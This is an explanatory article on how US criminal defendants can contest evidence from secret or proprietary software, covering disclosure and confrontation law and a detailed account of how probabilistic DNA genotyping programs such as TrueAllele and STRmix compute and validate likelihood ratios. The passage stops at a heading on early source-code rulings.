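# Contesting Evidence from Secret or Proprietary Algorithms in Criminal Courts

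## What can be kept secret about evidence, and what rights does a defendant have against it?

Criminal courts in the United States regularly hear evidence produced by software, such as statistics linking a defendant to a DNA sample, breath-alcohol readings, face-recognition matches, and scores for the risk of reoffending. Private companies write much of this software and treat its workings as confidential. Police forces and intelligence agencies also withhold some of their methods from defendants. Defendants have several constitutional and procedural rights they can use to contest such evidence, most of which developed around human witnesses and physical exhibits.

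When Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin, the judge had a report containing scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis could read his scores and check the criminal history and questionnaire answers used to produce them, but he could not see how the program calculated the scores because its maker treated the calculation as proprietary. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. As Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) recount in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, the court found it sufficient that Loomis could challenge the inputs and the scores, and that earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. The court also ordered that future reports carry a written warning that the program is proprietary, that its scores rest on group data, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's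 population. Loomis still could not find out whether any of those problems affected his own scores.

### Four kinds of secrecy

The secret in Loomis's case belonged to a company. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and makers of forensic software claim that protection for their source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. The prosecution often does not have the code either. The defence knows that the program exists, since the case against the defendant relies on its output, and may know the general method from patents and articles, but it does not know exactly how the program carries out that method. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* that some vendors also refuse research licences to academics who want to test their products.

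Police and prosecutors can also claim a privilege to keep investigative methods secret, on the ground that criminals who know how a tool works will learn to evade it. A judge weighs the public interest in secrecy against the defendant's need for the information, and can order disclosure. The defence typically knows from a police report or warrant application that officers used some tool, but not what the tool can do or how often it errs.

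The executive branch classifies information when it decides that disclosure would harm national security. An intelligence agency usually holds the information, and the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 governs how a criminal court handles it. The defence may know only that the prosecution has given the judge something under seal.

Investigators can also hide that they used a method at all, which leaves the defendant unaware that there is anything to ask for. One way is parallel construction, in which they build a second, disclosable account of how they found the evidence. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Privileged Methods, Parallel Construction* gives the example of cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a mobile-phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. The FBI made local police sign agreements not to disclose the devices, even in court, and to drop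 cases if necessary to keep the secret.

One product can combine several of these. Grayshift, whose GrayKey device unlocks iPhones, has argued in court that even the broad outline of how it works is a trade secret, and has also required police customers to sign non-disclosure agreements. A defence lawyer can use a subpoena to seek information from a company or a motion to seek it from a prosecutor, but neither helps until the lawyer has some reason to suspect that the secret exists.

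### Disclosure: Brady, Rule 16 and subpoenas

The constitutional rights described here bind both state and federal courts. The Federal Rules apply only to federal prosecutions, and each state has its own equivalents, some more generous and some less.

The basic constitutional duty of disclosure comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Prosecutors did not tell John Brady's lawyer about a statement in which Brady's companion admitted to the killing for which both men faced execution. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence violates due process if the evidence is "material either to guilt or to punishment", whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith. FindLaw's *Brady v. Maryland Case Summary* explains that Brady won only a new hearing on his sentence, because the statement would not have changed the verdict. Two limits on the duty matter for software. Evidence is material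 only if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result, and the prosecutor makes that judgement first, about the prosecution's own file. The duty also covers only what the prosecution and its investigators have or know, so it normally does not cover a programming error known only to the vendor.

Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 is broader in one respect, because it covers material that is useful to the defence even when it isn't favourable. Before the first version of the rule in 1946, federal defendants had no right to discovery, according to the American Bar Association, and civil litigants still get far more. The Federal Judicial Center's *A Summary of Responses to a National Survey of Rule 16* (2011) lists what the government must hand over on request: the defendant's own statements and criminal record, and documents and objects in its possession that are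 material to preparing the defence. Since December 2022 the government must also give a complete written statement of what its expert witnesses will say and why. But appellate courts generally expect the defendant to make a "threshold showing of materiality" first, according to *Federal Prosecutors Fail to Disclose EP2P Software*, which the defence practitioners Floyd and Sinclair wrote about a police program. A judge may also restrict or refuse discovery for good cause, sometimes based on a written explanation that the defence never sees.

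If the vendor has the material and the government does not, the defence needs a subpoena under Rule 17. Prosecutors can use grand juries and search warrants to get documents from outsiders, but a defendant has only the subpoena, as the New York County Lawyers Association (NYCLA) pointed out in its *Federal Courts Committee Comments on Proposed Federal Practice Rule Amendments*. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Watergate tapes case, the party requesting the subpoena must identify the material specifically and show that it is relevant and admissible. Some judges have demanded certainty that the material will be admitted. Some have read the rule as allowing subpoenas only for trial, so the defence cannot get a third party's records for a hearing on whether a search was lawful. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2026) found that subpoena practice is "almost nonexistent" in certain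 districts.

The committee has proposed to relax the test so that "likely" admissibility is enough, and to allow subpoenas for suppression, detention and sentencing hearings. Defence lawyers wanted a looser standard of relevance and materiality, while advocates for crime victims wanted to keep *Nixon* or tighten it. In September 2026 the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure asked the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy-making body, to approve the amendment. It could take effect no earlier than December 2027 on the rules committee's timetable.

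### Confronting a machine

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront and cross-examine the witnesses against them. The right covers "testimonial" statements, roughly those a person makes to create evidence for a prosecution. These can include laboratory reports. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution could not send a colleague to court in place of the analyst who had signed a blood-alcohol report.

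A program is harder to fit into this scheme. It takes no oath and has no memory or motive to probe, and appellate courts have often held that raw machine output is not a statement by a witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) similarly thought the hearsay rule unlikely to apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". One counterargument is that a programmer chose the thresholds and assumptions inside the software, so its output reflects a person's judgement that nobody has had to defend in court. The defence can question the technician who ran the program, but the technician may not know how it works. Abebe and colleagues describe courts and scholars as divided over the remedy. Some would put developers on the witness stand, while others would give the defence the source code or more opportunity to test the program.

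### Excluding evidence: suppression, Daubert and Frye

A defendant can try to have evidence thrown out because of how the police obtained it, or because the method behind it is unsound.

A defendant can first challenge evidence under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. If police violated it, the judge can suppress what they found and its "fruits", meaning later evidence they would not have obtained without the illegal search. There are exceptions, for instance where officers relied in good faith on a warrant or had an independent source for the same evidence. To challenge the truth of a warrant application, the defence must first make a substantial showing that the officer lied or was reckless (*Franks v. Delaware*, 1978). The defence can make these challenges only if it knows where the evidence came from. A tip from an unlawful wiretap may lead officers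 to follow a car until the driver commits a traffic offence, and if the police report begins with the traffic stop, the defence sees no illegal search to challenge.

The second route is the admissibility hearing, at which a judge decides whether scientific evidence may go to the jury. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which some states still follow, the method must be generally accepted in the relevant scientific field. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which the judge assesses reliability more directly, considering whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, whether there are standards for its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it. Both tests are fairly lenient, since judges tend to leave doubtful evidence for the jury to weigh, and appeal courts defer to the trial judge.

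There is little evidence so far that *Daubert*'s emphasis on testing and error rates makes access to software easier. Cen and colleagues surveyed 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a probabilistic genotyping program (software that uses a statistical model to compare a person's DNA with a mixed, faint or degraded sample). Judges refused to order disclosure in 12 of 13 cases under *Frye*, 3 of 4 under *Daubert*, and 6 of the 7 remaining cases, which were in Georgia and Virginia. Four *Daubert* cases are too few for a firm comparison, but with 21 refusals in 24 disputes, the choice of standard is unlikely to explain why judges denied access.

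The federal rules also have a gap. *Daubert* operates through Evidence Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, and it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a face-recognition result offered by a person who merely "pressed the button". In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close the gap. Some commenters said there was no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft so that a party offering AI output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain it, then held it back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years away.

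### The stages of a case, and why most stop early

Secrecy has different effects as a case moves forward.

| Stage | What happens | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Police use a tool to find a lead or a suspect | Officers decide what goes into the file, and there is no defence lawyer yet |
| Warrant | A judge hears the police alone and decides whether there is probable cause | The application may describe the tool vaguely or leave it out |
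| Discovery | The prosecution hands over what the rules require | The vendor may hold the material, or a judge may restrict it |
| Admissibility or suppression hearing | A judge rules on the method and on how police got the evidence | The defence must attack a method that its own expert cannot examine |
| Trial | The jury weighs the evidence | Cross-examination reaches the analyst but not the program |
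| Sentencing | The judge sets the punishment, largely free of the rules of evidence | A risk score can count without passing *Daubert* or *Frye* |
| Appeal | A higher court reviews the record | The judges may read sealed papers that the defence cannot answer |

Most defendants plead guilty before any hearing on the evidence. In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. A defendant must weigh the sentence offered against a heavier one after trial, and may be in jail while deciding, while a dispute over access to source code can take months. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea, evidence that merely undermines their witnesses. An ordinary guilty plea also gives up most objections to the evidence. A federal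 defendant who wants to plead guilty and still appeal a ruling on the evidence needs the consent of both the judge and the prosecutor.

A case can end in a plea because of a strong-looking number that no court has examined. Abebe and colleagues argue that the right to effective counsel may oblige defence lawyers to test forensic evidence before advising on a plea, but they add that most defence offices lack the staff to do it. The scale of the problem is hard to measure. The creator of STRmix, a DNA program, reported its use in more than 220,000 cases worldwide, while Cen and colleagues report more than fifty criminal proceedings with an admissibility hearing on TrueAllele, another DNA program. The comparison is rough because the products differ. Many of the untested results are probably correct, but long use in criminal cases is weak evidence of reliability if hardly anyone contested the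 results.

### The circular burden

Disclosure rules tend to require defendants to justify a request before they can see the material. Rule 16 requires a showing of materiality, and Rule 17 requires a showing of relevance, admissibility and specificity. Some threshold is reasonable because without one, lawyers could demand any document on the chance that it might help, and a company that is not a party to the case would bear the cost. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules kept a link to admissibility in its new draft to prevent "fishing expeditions".

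To get a program's code, the defence must give a reason to think that it contains a relevant fault, but reading the code may be the only way to find one. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" and show how it worked in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a 2015 California case about TrueAllele. The defence expert's declaration showed that she understood the program's method, and the appeal court took her understanding, together with the published patents and articles, as a reason to doubt that she needed the code. An expert who understood less would presumably have struggled to say what she was looking for. The court also treated a description of the method as though it described the program, but many different programs can fit the same description, and only some of them will contain a given error.

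New Jersey's appellate court instead ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code in *State v. Pickett* (2021), under a test of particularized need, which requires the defendant to show why the information matters to this defence. Pickett's lawyers could cite FST, a New York City DNA program whose code reviewers had found that it discarded some of the data, a step the published method did not reveal. Those reviewers had the code only because a federal judge had ordered its release in an unrelated case. In all three TrueAllele disputes that ended in disclosure, the defence relied on errors that independent review had found in comparable software. The first defendant to face a new kind of tool has no such findings to cite, and so must show a need for the code without them.

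The defence may face a lighter burden if it asks for something other than code. Abebe and colleagues argue that reading a program without running it reveals little about its error rate, and they would let the defence run it on samples of known origin that resemble the one in the case. A lawyer who makes that request does not have to know in advance where the fault lies. Cen and colleagues suggest that judges ask how unequal the two sides' access is, what minimum the weaker side needs to make its case, and whether a substitute such as a neutral expert or a secure test environment would still reveal a flaw. Both proposals depend on the defence knowing that police used the tool and having an expert to examine it. The Supreme Court has clearly guaranteed public funding for an expert only in narrow circumstances, chiefly for psychiatric evidence in capital cases.

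## How does DNA software produce its number, and how has it been tested?

A forensic DNA profile covers a tiny part of a person's genome. Laboratories examine about two dozen places, called loci, where a short sequence of DNA repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats at each locus varies between people, and each variant is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele per locus from each parent. A person with 12 repeats from one parent and 14 from the other has the genotype 12,14 at that locus. A person with 12 from both parents has the genotype 12,12 and is called a homozygote at that locus.

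To find the alleles, a laboratory makes millions of copies of the DNA at each locus, labels them with fluorescent dye, sorts them by length and measures the light. The output is a chart with a peak for each allele. The position of a peak gives the number of repeats, and its height, measured in relative fluorescence units (RFU), is roughly proportional to the amount of DNA. When a sample contains plenty of DNA from one person, the chart has one or two tall peaks at each locus, and laboratories that test the same sample agree on the profile.

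Samples from guns, door handles and clothing often contain DNA from several people. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the science of such mixtures in *DNA Mixture Interpretation* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They found that laboratories interpreting the same mixture can reach widely different results. One reason is that the peaks in a DNA profile don't show whose DNA produced them. Four peaks at a locus could come from two people with two alleles each, or from three or four people who share some alleles. Copying the DNA also creates stutter, small false peaks that usually sit one repeat away from a real allele and can look just like the alleles of someone who left very little DNA.

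Tiny samples add an element of chance. If only a few cells are available, the copying process may miss an allele that is present, which forensic scientists call drop-out. Drop-in is the opposite error, in which a stray allele appears in the profile although none of the contributors has it.

Suppose a suspect has alleles 12 and 14 at a locus, and the profile shows only 12. Either the suspect is not the source, or the 14 dropped out. Analysts working by hand had to make an all-or-nothing decision about such a locus. A common American method, the combined probability of inclusion, did not use peak heights and assumed that the profile showed every contributor's alleles. Probabilistic genotyping software instead assigns a probability to each possible explanation.

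### The likelihood ratio

The programs report a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead:

LR = Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)

E is the set of peaks, and the vertical bar means "given that". For a two-person mixture, H1 is usually that the DNA came from the suspect and one unknown person, and H2 that it came from two unknown people unrelated to the suspect. A ratio above 1 supports H1, a ratio below 1 supports H2, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. In 2018 the US Department of Justice adopted a verbal scale for the ratio, on which 2 to 100 is "limited support" and anything over a million is "very strong support".

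The odds that the suspect contributed equal the ratio multiplied by the odds before the DNA test. Suppose the other evidence had only narrowed the source down to a million people, all equally likely. The earlier odds would then be about one to a million, and a ratio of one million would make them roughly even. Treating the ratio itself as the odds that the suspect contributed is the "prosecutor's fallacy". It confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, like concluding that a four-legged animal is probably a cow because almost every cow has four legs.

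Even if the DNA were certainly the suspect's, that would not show how it got there. People shed DNA constantly and can carry someone else's from a handshake to a door handle. As Butler and colleagues point out, a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce similar ratios, though the bloodstain may be far better evidence of a crime.

The ratio also depends on the alternative the analyst chooses. In a textbook example that Butler and colleagues reproduce, the same peaks at two loci gave a ratio of 2,895 when the alternative source was an unrelated person, and 1,144 after a standard correction for shared ancestry. Assuming that the victim's DNA was in the mixture raised the ratio to 4,143. When the alternative source was the suspect's brother, the ratio was 8.

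### One locus, worked by hand

An example with one locus shows how an assumption enters the calculation. Suppose the profile shows only allele 12, which makes up 10% of the alleles in the population. The suspect's genotype is 12,14. There is one contributor and no drop-in. Any single allele drops out with probability d, and both copies of a homozygote's allele drop out with probability d².

If the suspect is the source, the 14 must have dropped out and the 12 must not have. The probability of that is d(1 − d), the numerator of the ratio.

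If an unknown person is the source, that person must have at least one 12. The probability of being 12,12 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and such a person shows a 12 peak unless both copies drop out, which gives 0.01(1 − d²). The probability of having one 12 and some other allele is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. That person, like the suspect, produces the observed profile only if the other allele drops out and the 12 does not, which gives 0.18d(1 − d). The whole ratio is therefore

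LR = d(1 − d) / [0.01(1 − d²) + 0.18d(1 − d)]

The table gives the result for three values of d, first for this locus and then for twenty identical, independent loci, whose ratios are multiplied together.

| Drop-out probability d | Ratio at one locus | Ratio over twenty loci |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4.5 | about 10 trillion |
| 0.05 | about 2.6 | about 150 million |
| 0.01 | about 0.84 | about 0.03 |

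When drop-out is common, the missing 14 is easy to explain, and the lone 12 supports the claim that the suspect left the DNA. When drop-out is rare, the lone 12 suggests someone whose type is 12,12. The suspect's type is different, so the evidence counts slightly against the claim. Raising the drop-out probability, d, from 0.05 to 0.3 changes the ratio at one locus by a factor of less than two, but multiplied across twenty loci, the change is a factor of about 70,000.

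This illustration is simplified. No real profile would show the same pattern at every locus, and the more advanced programs work out the chance of drop-out from the peaks instead of using one fixed value. But those programs also multiply their results across loci, so a small modelling choice that affects many loci in the same direction can greatly change the final number.

### How the programs use the peaks

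FST, the program that New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote for its own laboratory, worked much like the example, apart from its undisclosed step of discarding some data. It considered which alleles were present and ignored peak heights. It took its drop-out rates from tables based on the laboratory's experiments, with rates that depended on the locus, the amount of DNA, the number of contributors and whether they had left roughly equal amounts. In a 2012 paper, Mitchell and colleagues from the office tested FST on 454 mock samples, comparing them with the true contributors and with more than 1,200 non-contributors. Abebe and colleagues report that the city used FST in over 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017.

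TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by government forensic scientists in New Zealand and South Australia, also use peak heights. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a two-person mixture. At one locus, alleles 7 and 14 had peaks of about 600 RFU, while alleles 10 and 12 had peaks of about 300 RFU. The natural explanation is that someone with alleles 7 and 14 left twice as much DNA as someone with alleles 10 and 12. A mixture from one person with 7 and 10 and another with 12 and 14 would have the same four alleles but would fit the heights badly.

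From the peak data, TrueAllele calculated a 98% probability that the minor contributor had the genotype 10,12. Without those data, the probability would be about 2.7%, the share of the population with that genotype. The likelihood ratio for a 10,12 suspect at this locus is the first probability divided by the second, or about 37. The inclusion method, which treated all ten possible pairs of the four alleles as acceptable, gave a ratio of 4.

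A full mixture has too many combinations to check one by one, because the program must consider every contributor's genotype at every locus, along with their shares of the DNA, its degradation, stutter and random variation. TrueAllele and STRmix therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores the possibilities by random sampling. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026), a review of the field, identifies STRmix's version as Metropolis–Hastings. In the simplest form of MCMC, the program guesses all the unknowns and calculates how well that guess explains the peaks. It then makes a random change and calculates again. It keeps any change that makes the explanation more probable, and sometimes keeps one that makes it less probable so that it doesn't settle on the first decent explanation. After many thousands of steps, the share of steps spent on a genotype estimates that genotype's probability.

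Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. Perlin and colleagues ran 101 comparisons twice and found that the ratio typically varied by a factor of about two. A difference of that size is trivial for a ratio in the billions but might matter for one near 1.

The two programs differ in which peaks they use as data. Laboratories that use STRmix set a minimum peak height, called the analytical threshold, and exclude lower peaks as noise. TrueAllele uses peaks down to 10 RFU and is designed to model the noise mathematically. The programs also handle stutter and missing alleles differently.

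### What the analyst decides

Software has made the process more consistent, but people still choose several inputs. Circuit Judge Bove (2026) listed a TrueAllele analyst's choices in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a federal appeal about DNA on a gun in Pennsylvania. The analyst enters a hypothesis about the number of contributors, sets parameters for DNA degradation, and decides how many times to run the program.

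In the Virginia work that Perlin and colleagues describe, one operator estimated the number of contributors by counting peaks. A second, more experienced operator reviewed the output and could rerun the program for longer, with a different number of contributors, or with an allowance for degradation. A reporting scientist then chose a representative result from the runs that agreed with one another. The operators did these steps without comparing the results to the suspect's profile, which protects against bias but does not make the choices correct.

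The number of contributors to a crime-scene sample is an obvious point of dispute. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* (2025) notes that the true number is always unknown and an expert has to estimate it. Perlin and colleagues wrote that the assumed number has no major effect on TrueAllele's results as long as it is high enough. Butler and colleagues describe a proficiency test that suggests analysts' choices matter more than this across the field. Participants examined a four-person mixture in which some alleles had dropped out. They assumed three to five contributors and reported ratios from 100 to 10²⁸ (a 1 followed by 28 zeros), along with seven false exclusions. They used several programs and different hypotheses, so the assumed number of contributors cannot explain the whole spread.

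Researchers have begun to isolate this effect on real evidence. *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems* (2025) used STRmix and two other programs to analyze 152 mixtures from old Portuguese police cases, which experts had judged to contain DNA from two or three people. Nobody knows who contributed to those samples, so such studies can show how much a ratio changes but not which ratio is closer to the truth.

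### What a test can measure

There is no correct likelihood ratio to compare a program's answer with. Butler and colleagues stress that a ratio is "assigned" and never measured, since it depends on a model and assumptions as well as on the sample. A validation study, which tests a tool on samples whose contributors are known, can still show whether contributors get ratios above 1 and other people get ratios below 1, and whether repeated runs agree.

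Calibration is a more demanding test of whether the ratio is the right size on average. If a program is well calibrated, people who did not contribute should get a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most one comparison in a thousand. Testers can check that, but to check a ratio of a billion in the same way, they would need over a billion comparisons with non-contributors, or a statistical shortcut. The ratio in *Anderson* was 11.5 trillion. Programs produce numbers that large by multiplying across loci under the model, and ordinary validation studies cannot confirm them directly.

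### The Virginia study

The 0.005% false-positive rate that the appeals court cited in *Anderson* comes from the 2014 study by Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, and colleagues from the company and the Virginia Department of Forensic Science. Virginia had tightened its rules for reading mixtures by hand, which made 375 criminal cases inconclusive or much weaker. The department sent 144 cases to Cybergenetics, which produced reports on 92 mixtures from 72 of them. The operators estimated that 40 of the mixtures were consistent with two contributors, 65 with three and 8 with four (some fitted more than one number).

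TrueAllele linked a person to a mixture in 101 of 111 comparisons. To see how often it would link the wrong person, the researchers generated 10,000 random genotypes from each of three population groups and compared all of them with the 101 results, making 3.03 million comparisons. The ratio was above 1 in 133 of these, a rate of about 0.004%, and exceeded 1,000 in only one.

This is good evidence that TrueAllele seldom links a random stranger to a sample. It is weaker evidence for a brother or cousin of the real contributor, who shares more of the contributor's alleles, because the random genotypes did not simulate close relatives. The rate is also an average over 101 results, most of them strong, so it may not hold for a weak and degraded mixture. The study used real casework, in which nobody knew for certain who had contributed, so the researchers inferred that the 101 links were correct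 from the low false-positive rate and the agreement of manual methods on the clearer samples.

They also cited the even spread of the ratios, from weak to very strong, as support for the program's accuracy. This is a weak argument, because a program could produce evenly spread ratios and still assign the wrong one to each sample.

The study is stronger evidence against the manual methods. The average ratio was 113 billion for TrueAllele, 6.68 million for the inclusion method and 140 for the stricter version that Virginia had adopted. TrueAllele's results did not always favour the prosecution. In five comparisons the inclusion method supported a link and TrueAllele did not, and when the laboratory looked at those samples again, it agreed with TrueAllele's results.

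### The PCAST report and the developers' reply

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists who advised the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The panel considered probabilistic genotyping a clear improvement on manual methods. But it concluded that the published studies established the method's reliability only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount was above the method's minimum. It also objected that the developers had carried out most of the studies, and called for testing by independent groups.

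Perlin replied that the evidence already existed. In the letter *Commentary on: Thompson WC*, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) write that he gave the panel 34 validation studies at a meeting in 2016. Seven were peer-reviewed papers, and 14 of the 34 specifically addressed false inclusions. But the number of studies does not answer the objection about independence. Abebe and colleagues looked at eight TrueAllele validation studies on a list compiled by NIST. Perlin co-authored seven, and the eighth thanked him and two of his employees for guidance. By the time of the *Anderson* hearing, the government could cite 42 validation studies, but a larger total is reassuring only if some of the people choosing the samples had no stake in the result.

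The developers of STRmix replied with new data, pooling the internal validation tests of 31 laboratories, which covered 2,825 mixtures of three to six people (Bright and colleagues, 2018). Likelihood ratios moved towards 1 for both contributors and non-contributors as the amount of DNA fell and the number of people rose, which is how a sound program should behave when it has less information. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes the performance as consistent across laboratory kits, instruments and mixture ratios.

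The study directly addressed PCAST's concern about range by including mixtures with well over three contributors, and results from 31 laboratories are harder to dismiss than results from one company. But the laboratories were users of the program testing their own procedures, and its developers pooled the data. A good average over 2,825 mixtures could also hide poor results on a small group of difficult ones.

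### NIST's review

NIST published a draft of its own review in 2021 and the final version in December 2024. Butler and colleagues set out to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation using public information. They gathered 72 published studies of probabilistic genotyping software, 20 summaries of laboratories' internal tests, and the results of proficiency tests and interlaboratory exercises. They concluded that the public data lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. Published papers often showed results as dots on a graph without giving the likelihood ratios, the contributors' genotypes or how many alleles the contributors shared. Few laboratories published their internal tests.

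Several laboratories replied that accreditation auditors had already reviewed their tests, and invited the NIST team to inspect the data privately. The team declined because it wanted anyone to be able to check the data, and it thought a private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. Much of the missing information belongs to crime laboratories, many of them public bodies, and is unrelated to a vendor's source code. US quality standards require the laboratories to run these tests but not to publish them.

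Between the draft and the final version, Butler and colleagues also decided not to give an overall verdict on reliability, largely because there is no true ratio to compare results with. They still regard probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool, but they warn against applying a general success rate to a particular case. They argue that an assessor needs test data from known samples about as complex as the one in the case, with a similar number of people, amount of DNA and level of degradation.

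The review does describe one study that was as open as the reviewers want. Riman and colleagues (2024) ran STRmix on 265 profiles, from single-person samples to mixtures of six, at NIST, the FBI and ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped to develop the program. They published all the likelihood ratios from each laboratory, 913 for true contributors and 56,857 for non-contributors. Over 92% of the ratios agreed across the laboratories to within a factor of ten. All three laboratories used the same input files, contributor numbers and hypotheses, so the study shows that STRmix repeats its calculations well. It does not cover the disagreement that arises when laboratories measure the DNA and choose the contributor numbers and hypotheses themselves.

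### When two programs disagree

The best-known disagreement came in *People v. Hillary*, a New York case in which prosecutors accused Oral Nicholas Hillary of murdering 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in 2011. The DNA evidence was a faint mixture from under the boy's fingernails. Cybergenetics analysed the data with TrueAllele and reported an inconclusive result. Prosecutors then turned to STRmix, which produced a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that generated the data had not validated the program for its own use. Hillary was acquitted later that year. Neither the ruling nor the acquittal showed which program was closer to the truth.

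Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal drug case in which STRmix and TrueAllele had analysed the same small sample. STRmix found the evidence 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to the sample, while TrueAllele found it between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable, depending on the reference population. On the Justice Department's scale, the STRmix result counts as limited support and the TrueAllele result as very strong support.

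Thompson examined the calculation locus by locus. He traced the gap to small differences in the models, peak thresholds and estimated shares of DNA, and to what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used to assign ratios at some loci. He concluded that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that developers should test their programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

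Perlin, Butt and Wilson gave the simpler explanation that the programs had received different amounts of data. TrueAllele used 210 peaks across 21 loci, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 RFU, had 24 peaks across 14. When they ran STRmix themselves with a threshold of 10 RFU, it had 54 peaks and favoured exclusion by a factor of 4.8 million, close to TrueAllele's lowest figure. They also denied that the procedure was ad hoc, saying that a validation study supported the minimum value TrueAllele uses at a locus.

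Their experiment does account for much of the gap, but it also supports part of Thompson's argument. When they varied the STRmix threshold between 0 and 90 RFU, the strength of the exclusion ranged from as low as 3.35 to as high as 30.5 million, so this one setting could change the result by a factor of about nine million. More data did not always produce a stronger result, since the 30.5 million came from 38 peaks and the 4.8 million from 54. Laboratories sensibly fix the threshold in advance, at the height where they can reliably tell a peak from noise, because an analyst who tried several in one case would get several answers and be tempted to choose among them. But a defendant who sees only the final ratio cannot tell how much it depended on the threshold.

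In a comparison that Butler and colleagues summarise, Greenspoon and colleagues (2024) measured how common such gaps are by running both programs on 48 mock casework mixtures (18 with two people, 18 with three and 12 with four). The two ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of 152 comparisons, differed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 in 22%, and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Susan Greenspoon was also a co-author of the Virginia study.

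Many of those differences would not have changed an analyst's conclusion. In another study in the review, EuroForMix and MaSTR differed by a factor of a trillion on a three-person mixture, but both gave overwhelming support for the same conclusion. Greenspoon and colleagues judged that only 14 of their 152 comparisons, or 9%, differed in a way likely to affect the conclusion about a person. The worst disagreement involved a four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor. TrueAllele's ratio was less than one in ten million, which strongly supported exclusion, while STRmix's was over a million, which strongly supported inclusion. The researchers attributed this to how the programs treat missing alleles and stutter.

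Comparing programs can also expose coding errors. Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared STRmix with EuroForMix, an open-source program, on 129 mixtures of two to four people, and the discrepancies led them to an error in EuroForMix's code for stutter. For 84% of the known contributors without rare alleles, the two programs' results were within a factor of 100 of each other.

Agreement between programs is useful evidence, though programs that rely on the same assumption can make the same mistake. In *Anderson*, Cybergenetics ran programs from five other companies or groups on the same profiles and got ratios similar to TrueAllele's. In these studies, programs disagreed mostly on samples with many contributors or very little DNA from the person in question, which are also the samples where analysts most need the software. A crime laboratory may have only one such program, so an ordinary case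 may have no second ratio to compare.

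## Have courts made software companies show defendants their source code?

Courts have usually refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings in which the parties actively contested access to the code, and courts refused to compel disclosure in 21 of them. Courts ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett* in New Jersey, *United States v. Ellis* in a federal court in Pennsylvania, and *Commonwealth v. Watson* in Virginia.

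Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, keeps its own list, *TrueAllele Source Code*, which also has 24 entries, all from state courts. The two sets appear to be the same, except that the company leaves out *Ellis* and includes *State v. Deeds*, a Georgia case in which a judge refused access in February 2026. Neither set seems to include *United States v. Anderson*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a refusal a month later. Adding *Deeds* and *Anderson* to the earlier tally would bring it to 23 refusals in 26 disputes.

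The courts did not all decide the same question in the 21 refusals. For eight of them, the company's list shows only a ruling on admissibility that discussed the source code, with no separate order on a request for it. A judge may find that prosecutors have shown enough to put a DNA result before a jury without deciding whether the defendant should have seen the code. In seven others, the court refused access without hearing testimony on the subject. The refusals were also not all independent. Six came from Pennsylvania, where a 2012 appellate decision guided the five later cases. One of the three disclosures, in *Watson*, was unusual because nobody filed a motion to quash the request.

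### The early refusals: Foley, Chubbs and Wakefield

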